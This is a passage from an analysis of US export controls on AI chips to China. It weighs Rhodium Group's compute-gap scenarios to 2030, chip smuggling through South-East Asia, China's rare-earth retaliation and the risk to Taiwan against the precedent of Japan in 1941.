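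Patel doubted that Huawei could export 7-nanometre chips once Nvidia had moved on to 1.6 nanometres. Huang answered that design and software mattered more than finer printing. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 50 times better than the previous generation, although their transistors had improved by only about 75 per cent. His argument suggests that Huawei can make progress without EUV machines, but it is also a reason to expect Nvidia to stay ahead, because Nvidia has the better designs and software.

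Huang took a milder position in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He still wanted the world to build its AI on American technology, but he wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He didn't repeat the claim that the controls had sped up China's chip industry. That claim is an argument for selling more to China, and he had good reason to avoid it while the senators were looking into Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers with Nvidia's chips, so its absence is little evidence of whether it is right.

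### Two scenarios for 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published estimates of how different US policies would change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. Each scenario has one version in which China's own chip production grows weakly and another in which it grows strongly.

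| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional sales | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the US lead in 2027 from 6 times China's computing power to 12, as would happen if Chinese firms lost half of theirs. That is plausible, since The Korea Daily's *NVIDIA AI Chip* (2026) reports that China's AI sector has relied on smuggling and overseas rentals for nearly half of its computing resources. Anthropic cites another study that puts the lead at about 11 times if Washington tightens access. These estimates may share some data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

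In these scenarios, the assumptions that most favour Nvidia's argument are that strict enforcement is certain to make Chinese production grow strongly and that sales are certain to keep it weak. The gap in 2030 is then 5 times under either policy, so strict enforcement leaves the United States no worse off that year than selling to China would, and gives it a larger lead in the meantime. Under any less extreme assumption, the United States is better off with strict enforcement.

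Inverting the ratios makes the tie easier to understand, so the table below gives China's computing power in 2030 for every 100 units in the United States.

| American policy | Weak Chinese growth | Strong Chinese growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional sales | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Difference | 14 | 13 | |

Access to American computing power would give China another 13 or 14 units, about the same as the difference between Rhodium Group's weak and strong cases for Chinese production. Strict enforcement would therefore leave the United States worse off by 2030 only if it raised Chinese production by more than that difference. The units are approximate because the published ratios are rounded, and the comparison assumes that the United States has the same amount of computing power under both policies.

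### After 2030

Even if strict enforcement and sales leave the United States with the same lead in 2030, strict enforcement could leave it with a smaller lead later. Under strict enforcement with strong Chinese growth, the lead falls from 12 times to 5 times in three years, about 25 per cent a year. Under sales with weak growth, it falls from 7 times to 5 times, about 11 per cent a year. If both trends continued, the lead in 2033 would be 2.1 times under strict enforcement and 3.6 times under sales. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead until 2030 and a smaller one afterwards, as in the earlier examples where denial backfires only after several years.

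For this to happen, sales would have to keep Chinese production weak. That is unlikely, because Beijing kept most H200 chips out of the country to protect Huawei. If production grows strongly under both policies, the same projection gives a gap of 2.1 times in 2033 under strict enforcement and 1.3 times under sales. China's chipmakers would then be closing the window whatever Washington did, and American sales would help them close it faster.

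Both 2030 figures depend on how fast Chinese chipmakers can grow, which the two sides dispute. Presumably, sales to Chinese firms would slow the growth of Chinese production somewhat and strict enforcement would speed it up, but nobody knows by how much. A breakthrough in EUV machines could also take Chinese production above the strong case.

The compute gap also doesn't measure leverage. The United States can cut off a Chinese company's access to rented chips, but not to smuggled chips the company owns. If all 14 of the extra units China has under sales with weak growth were rented, Washington could cut them off in a crisis and raise the gap from 5 times to about 17 almost immediately. The gap is also 5 times under strict enforcement with strong growth, but in that case China owns the factories and Washington has nothing to cut off. Huang's side could make more of this advantage of sales.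 Beijing can see it too, which is one reason to expect it to limit how much its companies rent.

The ratios also exclude chips that Huawei might sell abroad after 2030, which are the sales Huang worries most about losing. If local companies use a Huawei data centre in Africa, it adds nothing to Chinese firms' computing power, but it earns Huawei revenue and gives developers a reason to write software for its chips.

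Rhodium Group says that either policy requires Washington to first close the indirect routes by which chips reach China. The trade through these routes is large. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade with China only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers are ordinary, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. It has become riskier since the November rule. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks have put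 loans for related data centres on hold.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. China would keep working towards self-reliance, and the United States would get neither the full 12-fold gap nor the leverage of being China's supplier.

### Rare earths

Japan could do little to retaliate against the oil embargo with one of its own, because its main export to the United States was silk, which Americans could replace with nylon. China, by contrast, refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and factory machines. The United States cannot quickly replace them, so China can respond to a US embargo by imposing its own.

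It did so twice in 2025. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Officials were slow to issue the licences, and in May Ford had to shut a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and other goods. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports and the United States lifted the software restrictions. Lutnick said in July that the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of the same bargain.

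The controls of 9 October went further and would have required a Chinese licence for many foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China said it would review case by case any exports for chips at 14 nanometres or below. Both provisions resembled American ones in the Huawei rule of 2020 and the controls of October 2022. Three weeks later, Washington suspended its new rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies in return for China suspending the 9 October controls.

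China therefore got back some chips and software and won a year's relief for the subsidiaries. It did not get EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory or an end to the equipment controls, and the United States still issued the data-centre rule in November 2026. Asia Society describes export controls since the rare-earth licensing as a contest in which both sides have leverage. So far China has used its leverage mostly to win back what Washington had recently taken away.

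The chip controls were only partly to blame for this. China introduced the April licences in response to tariffs, and it had restricted rare-earth exports to Japan as early as 2010, during a dispute over islands. But its October controls were a response to an American export rule, and it had learned from the American rules how to write its own. The weakness that China exposed in American supplies should therefore count among the drawbacks of the chip controls, though the United States had come to depend on Chinese rare earths long before it restricted any chips.

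Beijing could make the mistake that Huang accuses Washington of making, because each time China withholds rare earths, it gives investors another reason to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan started finding other suppliers after 2010 and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to around 60. American companies led the world in refining rare earths until the 1980s, so relearning the work should be easier than learning EUV lithography, though refining is dirty and China can undercut new producers on price.

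### Taiwan and the comparison with 1941

Van Evera's theory suggests that American officials, who usually ask how export controls affect China's strength, should also ask how they affect China's expectations, because leaders who foresee decline are more willing to take risks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A violent reaction is most likely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.

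Denying AI chips to China could make an attack on Taiwan more likely in two ways. Chinese leaders might decide that they had to take the island before American AI made it impossible. They might also think that they had less to lose. A war that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips, and the more completely the United States keeps Chinese AI companies from buying those chips, the less they would lose compared with their American rivals. China would still suffer, because it buys many other chips from Taiwan.

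Parts of the comparison with Japan in 1941 are sound. In both cases the United States tightened its restrictions over several years, and the rival already wanted to expand. Taiwan, which China claims, makes the advanced chips China is short of, just as the Dutch East Indies produced the oil Japan was short of. Japanese planners expected their naval strength to fall from 70% of America's to 30% within about three years. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario with weak Chinese growth, China's computing power falls from about 17% of America's to 8% in 2027 and 6% in 2030, a proportionally larger drop. The scenario with the largest US lead therefore also gives Beijing the most reason to fear delay.

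But chips, unlike oil, aren't used up. Japan's oil stocks would have run out within two years. A Chinese company that can't buy new chips falls behind its competitors, but it can keep using its old ones for years. Chinese leaders therefore have nothing like the deadline that hurried the Japanese cabinet in October 1941.

Unlike Japan, which had almost none, China also has substitutes. If Chinese chip production grows strongly under strict enforcement, China recovers from 0.8 units in 2027 to 2 in 2030. Leaders who expect that recovery have a reason to wait, so localization, which Americans fear because it weakens their controls, may make war less likely. An equipment ban tight enough to stop localization would do more to protect the American lead, but it would leave China with fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

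Seizing TSMC's factories would also be much less useful to China than seizing the oil wells in the Dutch East Indies was to Japan. Dutch engineers wrecked many of the wells, but Japan had much of the oil flowing again within two years. TSMC's factories need spare parts and engineers from ASML, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. Without them, the captured factories would be of little use to China.

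China could still hurt the United States by stopping TSMC's production, even if it gained no chips itself, and a blockade might be enough to do it. Japan had no such option because it couldn't cut off American oil. But American companies would keep the chips they already had. The United States has 12 times as much computing power as China, so China would have to double its own every year for more than three and a half years to draw level, even if the United States added nothing. The United States would probably add something, since TSMC and others are building factories there. A blockade would therefore be a slow and extremely dangerous way to catch up in AI.

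Computing power is also only one part of the balance between the United States and China. In 1941, Japanese planners expected to fall behind the United States in nearly everything that mattered in a naval war. China, by contrast, has been gaining in ships and missiles around Taiwan, and Xi said in January 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. Public optimism is weak evidence of what leaders think in private, but the military trends give him some grounds for it. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, which make a war far more dangerous for whoever starts it.

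The risk grows if Beijing comes to share Anthropic's view of AI. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American lead as a powerful deterrent, and that could be right if Chinese leaders think the lead will be used only to defend the status quo. But if they believe that whoever leads in 2028 will dominate for good, the prospect of recovering by 2030 would not reassure them. The more persuasive they find the argument that the lead will be decisive, the stronger their motive to prevent it. The American controls also come with no clear terms for lifting them, whereas Japan in 1941 knew what the United States wanted, even though it would not agree.

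China's behaviour up to the summer of 2026 suggests that its leaders did not think the next two years would decide everything. Beijing turned away most of the H200s its companies could have imported, accepting slower AI development in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. A government that expected those two years to be decisive would have let its companies import as many as they could get. But this was before the November data-centre rule, and such views can change quickly. Japanese hawks went from talking about opportunities to talking about vulnerability within months of the oil embargo.
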